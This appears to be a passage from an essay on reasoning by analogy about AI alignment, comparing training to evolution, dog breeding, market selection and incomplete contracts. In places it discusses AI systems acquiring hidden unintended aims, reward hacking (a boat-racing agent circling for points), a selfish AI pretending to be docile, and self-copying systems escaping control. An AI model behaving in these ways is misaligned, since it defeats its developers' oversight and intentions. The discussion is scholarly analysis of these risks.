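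The conclusion of the contraception argument could be true even if Byrnes is entirely right, because he is disputing a forecast about how people will build AGI. He says he has "no idea" whether AGI would be easier to make safe if an automated search designed it or if people did. Either way, he expects very difficult problems of *inner alignment*, which means getting a trained system to have the aims its training was supposed to give it. His post is therefore not evidence that trained systems will keep to their makers' aims.

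### The genome as training code

In the mapping Byrnes prefers, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for training and running a network, and the engineers take evolution's place. "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" he writes. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training by gradient descent, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained system.

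The relative sizes fit this mapping. The human genome is less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes concludes that people learn almost everything they know after birth. He later conceded that a count of synapses doesn't measure stored information, but he thinks the conclusion still holds. Training code is likewise small compared with the weights it produces. The weights hold most of what a chatbot knows, so in that respect they are more like an adult's brain than a genome.

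Byrnes pictures the brain as a learning system and a separate part that calculates rewards. He expects engineers to build something like the learning system and give it their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious and continuing by trial and error. Adults want what they have learned to want from their innate rewards and experience. The candidate inference is that a trained AI will want what it has learned to want from its own rewards and data, so a badly chosen reward is likely to produce bad aims.

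A 2024 comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* matches the code and the weights to the same things Byrnes does, but it matches evolution to the AI industry. Evolution "tries" to get creatures that are great at reproducing, and the industry tries to get AI systems that are helpful, harmless and honest. Since humans came to care about much besides reproduction, trained systems may come to care about much besides helpfulness. So the pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on matching natural selection to gradient descent.

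The commenter then uses the correspondences to test someone else's objections. One objection was that evolution influences people's values only indirectly, through a genome that has to steer their learning in new surroundings. Substituting the AI counterparts gives the claim that engineers influence a system's values only indirectly, through code that has to steer its training. That also seems true, so the objection doesn't identify a difference. Another objection was that each human generation has to start learning from scratch. New networks usually start from random weights too, and both children and networks learn from texts and teachers that carry over from one generation to the next.

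Putting the industry in evolution's place leaves out foresight. A company can notice that a system is dishonest and change the next one for that reason, which evolution cannot do. Mapping the genome to code also leaves out what happens after training. People keep learning all their lives, but a developer can stop training a network and run thousands of identical copies with fixed weights.

### The developer as a breeder

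*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a January 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the AI developer to a breeder. The breeder decides which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, and the developer decides which text a network learns from and which behavior earns a reward. The post's main example is the dog. Over some ten thousand years with people, dogs developed strong hormonal responses to human faces, along with smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

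The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had briefly made the same suggestion in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training because people can deliberately shape training, and he thinks breeding suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion". Suppose someone bred humans for friendliness and for *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. Christiano thinks they would quite likely show both traits across the range of things humans do now. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the program, he thinks it could still plausibly break down, but only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. This is more useful than saying only that breeding works, because it estimates where breeding would stop working.

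*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* lists several imperfections in its mapping and treats two of them as advantages for AI. Breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts each weight on each example. A dog's genome also can't represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion", while a language model can explain that idea at length. The post acknowledges that a system can have a concept without caring about it.

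Human learning resembles gradient descent more closely on both points. However, developers and breeders can choose what to reward, while nobody chooses a person's innate rewards, which sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good. Less reassuringly, networks generalize in odd ways, as in *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a system behave badly in many unrelated situations. A few recent rewards don't usually change people's values that much. According to the post, a dog with superhuman intelligence also probably wouldn't be good for humanity, since it might replace people with more devoted owners.

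The post goes too far in saying that developers have "complete control" over the reward. They can choose any rule they like for giving rewards, but the rule can respond only to what it detects. The post itself mentions chatbots that confirm a distressed user's delusions, and attributes this to training them to be enjoyable to talk to. Breeders have the same difficulty. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote Charles Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They add that breeders who knew nothing of genes often produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. The breeder mapping therefore supports an inference about behavior that developers can observe and have thought to check, but gives much weaker support for inferences about other behavior.

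### The market as natural selection

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich recount, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some variants must survive and reproduce more than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, because systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some get copied far more than others. Natural selection typically produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances. Hendrycks therefore expects competition to favor AI systems that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

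This mapping concerns a population of systems over many releases, and gradient descent plays little part in it. It could hold even if every training run produced exactly what the developer wanted, because a company with ruthless rivals may want a ruthless system. The other mappings leave out this competitive pressure.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses two definitions of natural selection. Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding satisfies them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. The conclusion about selfishness needs a narrower definition, in which selection is blind. Darwin drew this distinction when he wrote that "Man selects only for his own good" and nature only for the good of the creature itself. Hendrycks points out that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich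 agree that it doesn't affect whether the three conditions apply, but they think it determines whether the resulting AI systems will be selfish.

Lewontin's conditions, like "hill climbing", are an abstraction that does not imply the disputed conclusion that selection will make AIs selfish. Support for that conclusion has to come either from the comparison with wild animals or from evidence about what companies, customers and governments will select.

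Hendrycks answers that competition will leave developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that in aviation, rival airlines made flying steadily safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. They also mention that engineers design new variants with some idea of what they will do, and that companies borrow from one another, so the lines of descent are tangled. The market mapping tends to leave out both of these features.

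Boudry and Friederich propose treating AI systems as domesticated for as long as people control which ones get copied. By that test, most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they choose their own mates. A system that copied itself without supervision would have "gone feral", and if the copies varied, blind selection could begin. In that case, they share Hendrycks's fears. They also warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People bred the American Bully XL for aggression, and an army could select AI weapons for aggression in much the same way.

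### Where the inferences conflict

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The chatbot then talks to a customer who would be happier with a confident guess.

On the gradient-descent mapping, admitting ignorance went along with high scores in training, but so did pleasing the rater. The chatbot may have ended up pursuing either goal, and in the new situation they lead to different answers. On the genome-as-code mapping, we look at the rewards themselves. If the raters in fact preferred confident answers, the chatbot will guess, much as a person might after years of praise for sounding sure. On the breeder mapping, it will admit ignorance if the company rewarded admissions and included customers like this one in training. On the market mapping, this chatbot's behavior matters less than which chatbots customers keep paying for. If they prefer chatbots that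 guess, those will spread, even though the company's training worked.

The breeder and market mappings conflict over who sets the selection criterion. If a trait sells well but developers dislike it, it should disappear under the breeder mapping and spread under the market mapping.

The gradient-descent and breeder mappings conflict less than they seem to. Breeders let friendly dogs reproduce and got friendly dogs, which have no more wish to maximize their descendants than people do. Dogs and humans therefore support the same inference, that selection doesn't produce a desire for the score itself. This looks like a failure in humans only because the argument treats reproduction as what the designer wanted. Dog breeders wanted friendliness and used reproduction as a means to get it. Developers use reward in the same way, and few of them would want a system that craved it. According to the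 selective breeding post, faulting humans for not maximizing their genetic fitness is like faulting a language model for not maximizing its reward.

Disagreement remains about whether the behavior that developers selected will continue in situations unlike training. Dogs give some reason to think it will, but no dog has had the abilities that worry Soares.

### Picking a source to suit the conclusion

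When several sources for an analogy are available, a writer can choose the one that leads to the desired conclusion. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accuses people who argue about AI risk of doing this often. One of his examples is an analogy that Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, mentioned in a podcast interview. It compares training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. He also asks why people who argue that training can instill the wrong goals choose human evolution as their analogy rather than learning within a human lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also rejects human evolution as a guide to how AI capabilities will grow.

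Barnett accepts that comparing AI to a chimpanzee can show that misalignment is logically possible. He denies that it shows misalignment is plausible, because the only evident reason to choose a chimpanzee over a retriever is that the chimpanzee creates a more frightening picture. He would accept analogies as evidence if people first looked for all the relevant cases and then counted how they turned out, but he would mostly prefer detailed arguments about AI itself.

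One commenter on his post pointed out that the interview had also discussed a rival analogy, AI as a tool like Google Maps, and that comparing several analogies is a good guard against bias. Barnett replied that this was a weak rival because intelligent optimists about AI don't think it is like Google Maps. The same commenter defended the chimpanzee analogy as a correction to the idea that AI will turn out well if people treat it like a well-raised child. Barnett agreed that appearances can deceive, but asked for evidence that they do in this case.

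Barnett had called his own optimistic picture of future AI a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Another commenter objected that this also relies on an informal comparison, but one in which nobody can see what is being compared with what. An analogy, the commenter argued, at least makes the comparison visible. This is a reasonable defense of analogies whose correspondences are explicit, but it doesn't help the chimpanzee analogy much, because the interview left out what the chimpanzee's wild ancestry or adult strength corresponds to in an AI system.

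A third reply was that most people need something concrete to think with, so giving up analogies would be a losing strategy. The commenter suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining either why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. This answers most of Barnett's charge, as long as the alternative is one an opponent would choose.

### Fixing the correspondences before arguing

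A writer can avoid much of this trouble by stating the correspondences before drawing any conclusion, including the items that have no partner. For the contraception argument, the statement might read:

- Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent.
- The genome corresponds to the weights.
- Reproductive success corresponds to low error in training.
- Human desires correspond to whatever the trained system pursues.
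- Nothing in the source corresponds to the developer's intentions.

As the last line shows, an argument that AI will disappoint its developers needs a further premise about how the developers' intentions relate to the training error, and the human case can't provide that premise.

The next step is to test the argument against at least one other source, preferably one where the supposed cause was present but the result was different. Dogs mostly don't disappoint the people who bred them, so the writer can't claim that selection for one result always produces creatures that disappoint whoever selected them. Perhaps the trouble arises only when selection acts on a distant outcome, such as the number of surviving offspring, and not when it acts on the behavior someone wants. AI training includes both kinds of selection. A reward for a correct final answer in mathematics acts on an outcome, while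 a rating of how honest a reply sounds acts on behavior, or at least on its appearance. An argument from dogs to friendly AI needs the same test, using cases where breeding turned out badly, such as the Bully XL or the poisonous potato.

The correspondences then have to stay the same throughout the argument. Suppose someone argues that gradient descent is like natural selection, that natural selection produces selfish creatures, and that gradient descent will therefore produce selfish AI systems. The first premise pairs reproductive success with low training error. The second is true of organisms because they compete to leave copies of themselves. But a typical training run adjusts a single network that isn't competing to reproduce, so under the first pairing nothing corresponds to leaving copies. The conclusion requires reproduction to correspond to being adopted and copied in a market,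 but then gradient descent no longer corresponds to natural selection.

As with the baseball pitchers, a writer may use two mappings if each supports a complete argument. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI system could work out how people select among systems and pretend to be docile. They reply that this seems to presuppose the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. The objection does look circular as a defense of the market mapping. Someone could instead use the gradient-descent mapping to argue that training gives a system unwanted aims, which the system would then hide. That argument isn't circular, but it gets no support from Lewontin's conditions, and it has to show that training produces such aims.

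## Sorting similarities, differences and unknowns by relevance

After fixing the correspondences, a writer can fill in Hesse's two-column table fairly quickly, but it is harder to say which rows matter. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest table, which compares the Earth with the moon for someone wondering whether people live on the moon. Both bodies are spherical, but the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon doesn't. The difference matters more than the similarity here, because people need air and have no particular need to live on a sphere.

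### Why counting fails

Counting similarities and differences is far too generous a test of an analogy. Logic textbooks often advise that an analogy gets stronger with each similarity and weaker with each difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this advice after restating it as an explicit rule, under which one shared feature is enough to give the conclusion some support. By that rule, even comparing swans with line segments would lend a little support to the idea that equal line segments gather in groups.

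The count also depends on how finely someone divides the features. Reid could have listed "gets its light from the sun" and "gets its heat from the sun" separately, which would have raised the count without teaching him anything about Mars. A writer comparing AI training with evolution can count "proceeds by small steps" and "proceeds by very many steps" as two similarities or as one.

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2021) quotes a 1936 textbook by George Joyce that reduces analogy to a bare form. If two things share property M and the first also has property P, then the second has P too. Joyce added that the inference is worthless unless M and P are causally connected. Norton points out that even a causal connection isn't enough. Whales live underwater as fish do, and living underwater is causally connected to having gills, but whales breathe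 air.

A row in the table is relevant if its feature helps to produce or prevent the feature in the conclusion. Finding that out takes knowledge of the source that Reid lacked. The target needs checking too, because an animal with lungs, such as a whale, can live underwater without gills.

### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy:

1. *Observable similarity.* The source and target must share some features that people can observe without a theory, as echoes resemble reflections.
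2. *A causal link.* The vertical relations in the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target.
3. *No essential difference.* Nobody must have shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

An analogy that fails these conditions gives its conclusion no support, however many similarities it has. This test is much better than counting similarities, but each condition excludes some good arguments.

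The chemist Joseph Priestley made one such argument in 1769. A hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force on things inside it, and according to Newton's theory a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on things inside it. Priestley suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance, and he was right. The gravitational half of the comparison came from mathematics rather than observation, so a strict requirement that similarities be observable would exclude his argument. It would also exclude most comparisons between AI and human institutions, such as comparing a reward signal to a salary, because the things compared don't look alike.

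The causal condition rules out analogies in mathematics, which don't involve causes. It also rules out arguments from strong correlations that nobody can yet explain, such as Benjamin Franklin's prediction that pointed rods would attract lightning. In a 2011 draft of his chapter on analogy, Norton also objects that Hesse lists several rival accounts of causation and leaves it unclear which one to apply. This matters more for a formal theory than for someone filling in a table, who can say that air keeps people alive without first settling what a cause is.

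The problem with the third condition is the word "essential", as the history of heat shows. Many physicists in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries concluded that heat was a fluid because its flow resembled that of water. A fluid can move, but its total amount stays the same. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other, so the total amount of heat can change. Hesse held that the analogy then became unacceptable, because conservation was so central to the theory of fluid flow.

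Her verdict applies to the whole analogy, whatever anyone infers from it. In the earlier example of hot coffee joined to an ice cube by a metal bar, the fluid analogy suggests that the ice gains as much heat as the coffee loses. Apart from leakage into the air, this is correct, because the process does no work. The analogy also suggests that a steam engine gives off as much heat as it took from the boiler, just as all the water that reaches a water wheel leaves it. This is false, because some of the heat has become work. The discovery that heat is not conserved therefore refutes the inference about the engine but not the one about the coffee.

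Whether a difference is essential therefore depends on the conclusion. The encyclopedia makes the same objection with an example from geometry. A flat rectangle and a solid box differ in ways anyone might call essential, but mathematicians can still draw good analogies between them.

### Bartha's procedure

Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, builds his own account around this dependence on the conclusion. He calls it the *articulation model*, because the person making the argument must first articulate the vertical relation in the source. As a procedure, it runs like this:

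1. State how the source's known features produce or explain the feature that the argument wants to carry over.
2. List everything that this explanation depends on. These are the *critical factors*.
3. Find the counterpart of each critical factor in the target.
4. Check the counterparts. At least one must be a known feature of the target, and none may be a known failure. A known failure is a *critical difference*, and it defeats the argument.

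The explanation can be causal, but Bartha also accepts other kinds, such as mathematical proofs and statistical correlations. He does not expect the steps to be applied mechanically. He imagines an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but moderately skeptical critic, who can dispute the list of critical factors or the choice of counterparts.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, discusses an analogy between rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

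The first step is to write out a proof for rectangles. Call the sides x and y. Since the perimeter is fixed, x + y = c, where c is half the perimeter. The area is

A = xy = x(c − x) = cx − x²

The slope of this curve is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. Then y = c/2 as well, so the rectangle is a square. With a perimeter of 20, for instance, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 6 by 4 rectangle has an area of 24.

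The proof depends on the formulas for perimeter and area, on the perimeter's being fixed, and on the *first derivative test*, a theorem that locates a maximum by finding where the slope is zero. All of these have counterparts for boxes. If the edges are x, y and z, fixing their total length means that x + y + z = c, where c is now a quarter of the total. The volume is

V = xyz = xy(c − x − y)

This formula has two variables and the area formula had one, but a similar theorem covers functions of two variables. A box also has eight corners and can hold water, but these differences don't matter because the proof doesn't involve either of them. The conjecture about the cube passes the check.

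Anyone who wants more than a conjecture can finish the calculation. The slopes in the x and y directions are y(c − 2x − y) and x(c − x − 2y). Both are zero when x = y = c/3, so z = c/3 too. If the edges add up to 36, a cube has a volume of 27 and a 2 by 3 by 4 box has a volume of 24.

Even here, someone has to choose which quantities correspond. The encyclopedia's version pairs the rectangle's perimeter with the box's surface area instead of the total length of its edges. The cube still has the largest volume under that pairing, but the algebra is different, so an advocate should say which claim the argument is about.

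### What passing the check shows

If an argument passes, its conclusion is worth investigating. Bartha defends this standard with a thought experiment. Suppose a mathematician once knew as little about rectangles as she now knows about boxes. She would have been wrong to dismiss the idea that the square has the largest area, since she would later learn that it does. Her present knowledge of boxes matches her earlier knowledge of rectangles in every respect the proof depends on, so she shouldn't dismiss the idea that the cube has the largest volume either.

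The defense gives a reason to keep an open mind but doesn't establish how likely the conclusion is. The check is also awkward for arguments about AI because only known failures count against an analogy, so the less people know about the target, the fewer failures they can find. An analogy passes even if the writer knows that one critical factor holds and knows nothing about nine others. Bartha does have a second stage that ranks the arguments that pass by how strong the explanation in the source is, how much of it the target is known to share, and whether other analogies support the same conclusion. A writer can also report how many critical factors are still unknown.

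### An employment contract and a reward function

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designer of an AI system with an employer, the system with a worker, and the system's *reward function* with the contract between employer and worker. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation.

A *complete* contract would state what the worker receives for every possible action in every situation, but real contracts almost never do. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't mention hurricanes, though neither party would expect a delivery after one had destroyed the crop. Reward functions have similar gaps. The AI company OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system scored highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished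 the race.

In the paper's main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases.

Employers get acceptable work from incomplete contracts, so someone might conclude that designers should be able to get acceptable behavior from incomplete reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't argue this, but their account of the vase is enough to test it.

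They explain the worker's behavior by things outside the written contract. She might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or get a bad reputation. Even if nobody found out, she might feel guilty. She can predict all this because she knows what people around her condemn. In unclear cases, she and her employer can turn to lawyers and courts, which read *implied terms* (obligations the parties never wrote down) into a contract. Both of them know this before she starts work.

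In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) restate the comparison in Hesse's vocabulary and list its similarities in a table. They acknowledge that they list no negative analogy. The table below includes most of their similarities and adds differences and unknowns. Its last column shows whether each feature helps explain why the worker spares the vase.

| Worker and employer | AI system and designer | Mark | Part in the explanation |
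|---|---|---|---|
| The employer can't foresee every situation | The designer can't either | Positive | Explains the gap in the contract, not the worker's care |
| Drafting more terms costs time and money | Engineering a fuller reward does too | Positive | Explains the gap only |
| Courts can't verify some things the employer cares about | Known methods can't reward some things the designer cares about | Positive | Explains the gap only |
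| The parties may plan to renegotiate | Designers may plan to revise the reward | Positive | None |
| The parties bargain over the terms | The system doesn't bargain over its reward | Negative | None |
| The worker knows what people would condemn | Some systems can predict this and others can't | Neutral until someone names the system | Critical |
| The worker has interests of her own, such as keeping her pay | The designer sets the system's goal | Negative | Critical, because penalties work through these interests |
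| Courts, employers and neighbors impose penalties | Nobody can fine or shun the robot to any effect | Negative | Critical |
| The worker would feel guilt or shame | Training might produce a reliable aversion to condemned acts | Neutral | Critical when nobody is watching |
| Courts fill gaps with implied terms | No court does this for a reward function | Negative | Critical in unclear cases |

The encouraging conclusion fails because it depends on what fills the gaps, while the positive rows explain only why both employers and designers leave them. Adding more reasons for leaving gaps would lengthen the positive list without strengthening the argument.

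Some of the relevance marks need an argument to support them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the worker's own interests a "seemingly critical difference", because economists assume that workers need incentives, while an AI system apparently just takes the goal its designer gives it. They answer that a reward function which leaves out part of what the designer wants already creates a conflict, because the system then does well on its reward while leaving the designer worse off. This answer supports the conclusion that conflicts will arise. It doesn't show that a penalty would work the same way in the vase example, because a fine deters the worker only if she would rather keep her money.

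Both papers also count completion by a third party as a similarity, whereas the table above treats the work of courts as a difference. LaCroix and Bengio's example of completion in AI is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data or tasks. The phrase "completion by a third party" fits both, but a court decides what the contract already required, while fine-tuning after an accident changes what the robot does next time. The worker is careful as she walks toward the vase because she can anticipate the court's decision.

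The row about knowing what people condemn has changed most since 2018. A current chatbot can usually explain why a mover should avoid a customer's vase, and a robot controlled by such a model might know this too, but a robot trained only on boxes in an empty room would not. For a system with this knowledge, the row becomes positive, at least in ordinary situations. The row about guilt stays neutral, since a system can predict disapproval without trying to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building a counterpart to guilt by penalizing the system whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful. We would have to study AI, rather than contracts, to learn whether training could make such an aversion dependable in unfamiliar situations.

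### What survives of the contract analogy

The comparison better supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main observation, that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, because every reason for leaving gaps in contracts has a counterpart in the design of rewards. This inference doesn't depend on courts, so their absence from reward design doesn't weaken it. Learning the reward from people's comparisons of answers, as chatbot developers do, doesn't close all the gaps, because people can compare answers in only a limited number of situations.

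A more specific inference comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on harder-to-measure skills, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it difficult to reward the car for accommodating other drivers. The designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed, so that it doesn't overwhelm the less reliable reward for cooperation.

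The explanation in the school depends on one result being easy to measure and another being hard, and both have counterparts in driving. It also depends on a trade-off, since test preparation takes time from other things. A network may not face the same trade-off, because further training might improve both speed and cooperation. This row is neutral, so the inference passes the check, and the table shows that a designer would need to find out whether the trade-off exists.

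Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further. They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function, as the worker does. They think the system should learn to work out what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are, rather than have designers write the community's values into it, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

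Their case against simpler remedies is persuasive. A designer might penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but if the boxes contained equipment that doctors urgently needed for trauma patients, nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase could be sacred to those same patients. No fixed penalty gives the right answer in all these cases. Still, the human example shows only that norms *can* fill the gaps, while the conjecture is that nothing else can. A robot could also stop and ask, for example. The analogy therefore makes norm-reading AI well worth investigating, but it doesn't establish that every solution needs it.

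LaCroix and Bengio also turn the comparison around, with machine learning as the source and companies as the target. Programmers had little success writing explicit rules for tasks such as translation, and neural networks trained on examples did much better. LaCroix and Bengio infer that companies might serve the common good better under broad principles interpreted by human judges than under precise rules with loopholes. They defend the argument with textbook guidelines that Bartha collected, noting that the similarities are numerous and the conclusion is fairly weak.

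Under Bartha's procedure, we would instead ask why the networks succeeded. LaCroix and Bengio give two main reasons. A network can represent patterns too complicated for any manageable set of rules, and an automatic process adjusts it to reduce its errors, so nobody has to design it by hand. Human judges are like the network in the first respect, since people recognize much bad conduct that they can't define. The human counterpart to automatic error correction is less clear. Courts revise their principles, but they see far fewer cases than a network does and often have no agreed measure of error. On this analysis, the proposal is worth investigating, but the number of similarities doesn't strengthen the case for it.

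### Norton's objection

Norton thinks the search for a general scheme is a mistake. In his view, each new version adds categories and conditions to fix the last one's failures, but always leaves some crucial judgment to intuition. Bartha's procedure, for instance, relies on knowing what an explanation depends on, so a complete set of formal rules for analogy would also need formal rules for explanation, causation and everything else that can appear in a vertical relation.

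Norton's alternative is the *material theory of induction*, which holds that facts about the particular subject, rather than any general rule, justify an inference. An argument from analogy needs a *fact of analogy*, his term for a fact that covers both the source and the target. He illustrates this with Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark area ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join the bright area. On Earth, the rising sun similarly lights mountain peaks before the plains.

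According to Norton, Galileo's inference from the Earth to mountains on the moon works because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, regardless of how many other similarities the two share. The points of light on the moon must therefore be high ground, and Galileo could use geometry to calculate that some of the mountains were about four miles high. In the draft of his chapter, Norton says Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

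Engineers treat one well-known analogy in just this way. When hot gas flows through a cool tube, friction with the walls takes momentum from the gas, and the walls also take heat from it. The *Reynolds analogy* states that the two processes match, and engineers write it as an equation:

f/8 = St

Here f measures the loss of momentum and St the transfer of heat. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to estimate heat transfer. They take measurements to find out how far they can trust the analogy, so they don't need a theory of how to weigh similarities against differences. The equation is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow.

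Bartha accepts that no universal logic of analogy exists, and says he never meant to supply one. He also agrees that Norton's account fits Galileo well, but objects that it gives little guidance when nobody yet knows the common principle. A mathematician can make a sensible conjecture about the cube before anyone has formulated a theorem that covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Once she has the theorem, she no longer needs the analogy. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks also lacked a known common principle, since they had no independent evidence that atoms vibrated like forks.

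An example from archaeology is harder. The San people of southern Africa have used certain images in recent times to represent religious ideas and hallucinations. Archaeologists have interpreted similar images the same way in rock art made by the San's ancestors about 3,000 years ago and in European caves from at least 20,000 years ago. A principle covering all these cases would have to be something like "humans use certain motifs to represent hallucinations", which is much too broad to justify a conclusion about a particular cave.

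Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, replies that he was explaining what makes an analogical inference good, not how scientists find good analogies. A true fact of analogy can make an inference good even if the scientist is unaware of it. Without such a fact, the inference is a fallacy. He says the tuning-fork argument had no justification because atoms don't produce light in that way. He adds that an account with both formal and factual elements, of the kind Bartha wants, could be quite useful in practice.

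Norton and Bartha therefore disagree less than they first seemed to. Only someone who knows whether the common fact is true can get a verdict from Norton's test, and a physicist deciding in 1871 whether to measure the spectrum of hydrogen didn't know. That physicist could have used Bartha's check to conclude that the measurement was worth making. But Norton is right that only facts about atoms could settle whether the tuning-fork theory was true.

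The same division applies to contracts and AI. The teachers and the boat-racing system may share a common fact, that anything which adapts to an incomplete measure of success will neglect what the measure leaves out. If researchers established how far this holds for trained networks, they could drop the teachers from the argument, just as Galileo could have dropped the Earth. They can't do the same with the encouraging inference from the worker and the vase while its critical differences remain, because any common fact that supported it would have to cover both a worker who fears a fine and a robot that doesn't.

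## What a proof of shared mathematics does and does not carry over

Norton asks for a fact that covers both source and target, and an equation that holds in both looks like an ideal candidate. Two systems stand in a *formal analogy* when the same equations describe them, whatever they are made of. A common example pairs an electric current in a wire with smoothly flowing water in a pipe:

I = V / R  (Ohm's law)

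Q = ΔP / Rₚ  (Poiseuille's law)

Here I is the current, V the voltage and R the resistance of the wire. Q is the volume of water that passes each second, ΔP the difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe, and Rₚ the pipe's resistance to flow.

Whatever follows from the shared equation is true of both systems. Doubling the voltage doubles the current, so doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow. This certainty makes a formal analogy look like the strongest kind of mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes. The argument can be a proof because the equations for twisting and for ideal fluid flow have the same form, even though it would not meet Hesse's requirement of observable similarity.

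The proof covers only what the shared equation contains. A wire's resistance is R = ρL/(πr²) and a pipe's is Rₚ = 8ηL/(πr⁴), where L is length, r is radius, ρ depends on the wire's material and η on the fluid. Doubling the radius therefore cuts a wire's resistance to a quarter and a pipe's to a sixteenth. Cutting the wire also stops the current, whereas cutting the pipe lets water pour out.

### Selection as a noisy gradient step

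A similar result connects natural selection with gradient descent. It treats a genome as a point x in a space with many dimensions and fitness as a height f(x) above each point. The *gradient* g is the direction in which fitness rises fastest, with a length equal to the steepness. Gradient descent on error is the same procedure upside down. The simplest version of the result makes six assumptions:

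- The fitness function stays fixed.
- A genome is a fixed-length list of numbers that can vary continuously.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are infinitesimally small.
- The population is a single parent, which produces an exact copy of itself and one mutant. One of the two becomes the next parent.
- Genomes never mix.

Selection can be a matter of luck, provided that a fitter mutant has a better chance of winning. The derivation then takes four steps.

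1. A mutation m changes fitness by about g · m, which is the length of m times the steepness times the cosine of the angle between m and the gradient.
2. The mutant's chance of winning therefore depends only on the length of m and on that angle.
3. Every mutation that leans to one side of the gradient has a mirror image that leans equally far to the other side. The two are equally likely to arise and equally likely to win, so on average their sideways parts cancel.
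4. Every uphill mutation also has an exact opposite that goes downhill. They are equally likely to arise, but the uphill one wins more often. The average step therefore points straight up the gradient.

Assuming a population of one is a severe restriction, but there are two ways to relax it. The first is to assume that mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everybody or dies out before the next appears. The same derivation then works with "spreads to everybody" in place of "wins". The second is to allow many mutations at once and let genomes mix, as they do in sexual reproduction. Because the mutations are tiny, none of them alters the effect of another, and because genes eventually mix throughout the population, each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect. The population's step is then the sum of the mutations that spread, each of which points up the gradient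 on average. This second version still needs the first four assumptions, and it doesn't allow one species to split into two.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closely related result for neural networks. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight and keeps or rejects the change according to its effect on the error. For small mutations, this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. In simulations with shallow and deep networks, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size. They add that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that change a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

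### A worked case

Suppose a genome has two coordinates and the gradient is (3, 4). Each coordinate of the mutation, m₁ and m₂, is a random number with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical mutation moves each coordinate by 0.1. The mutant's fitness gain is Δf ≈ 3m₁ + 4m₂, and its chance of winning is a logistic function of the gain, which is nearly a straight line for small gains:
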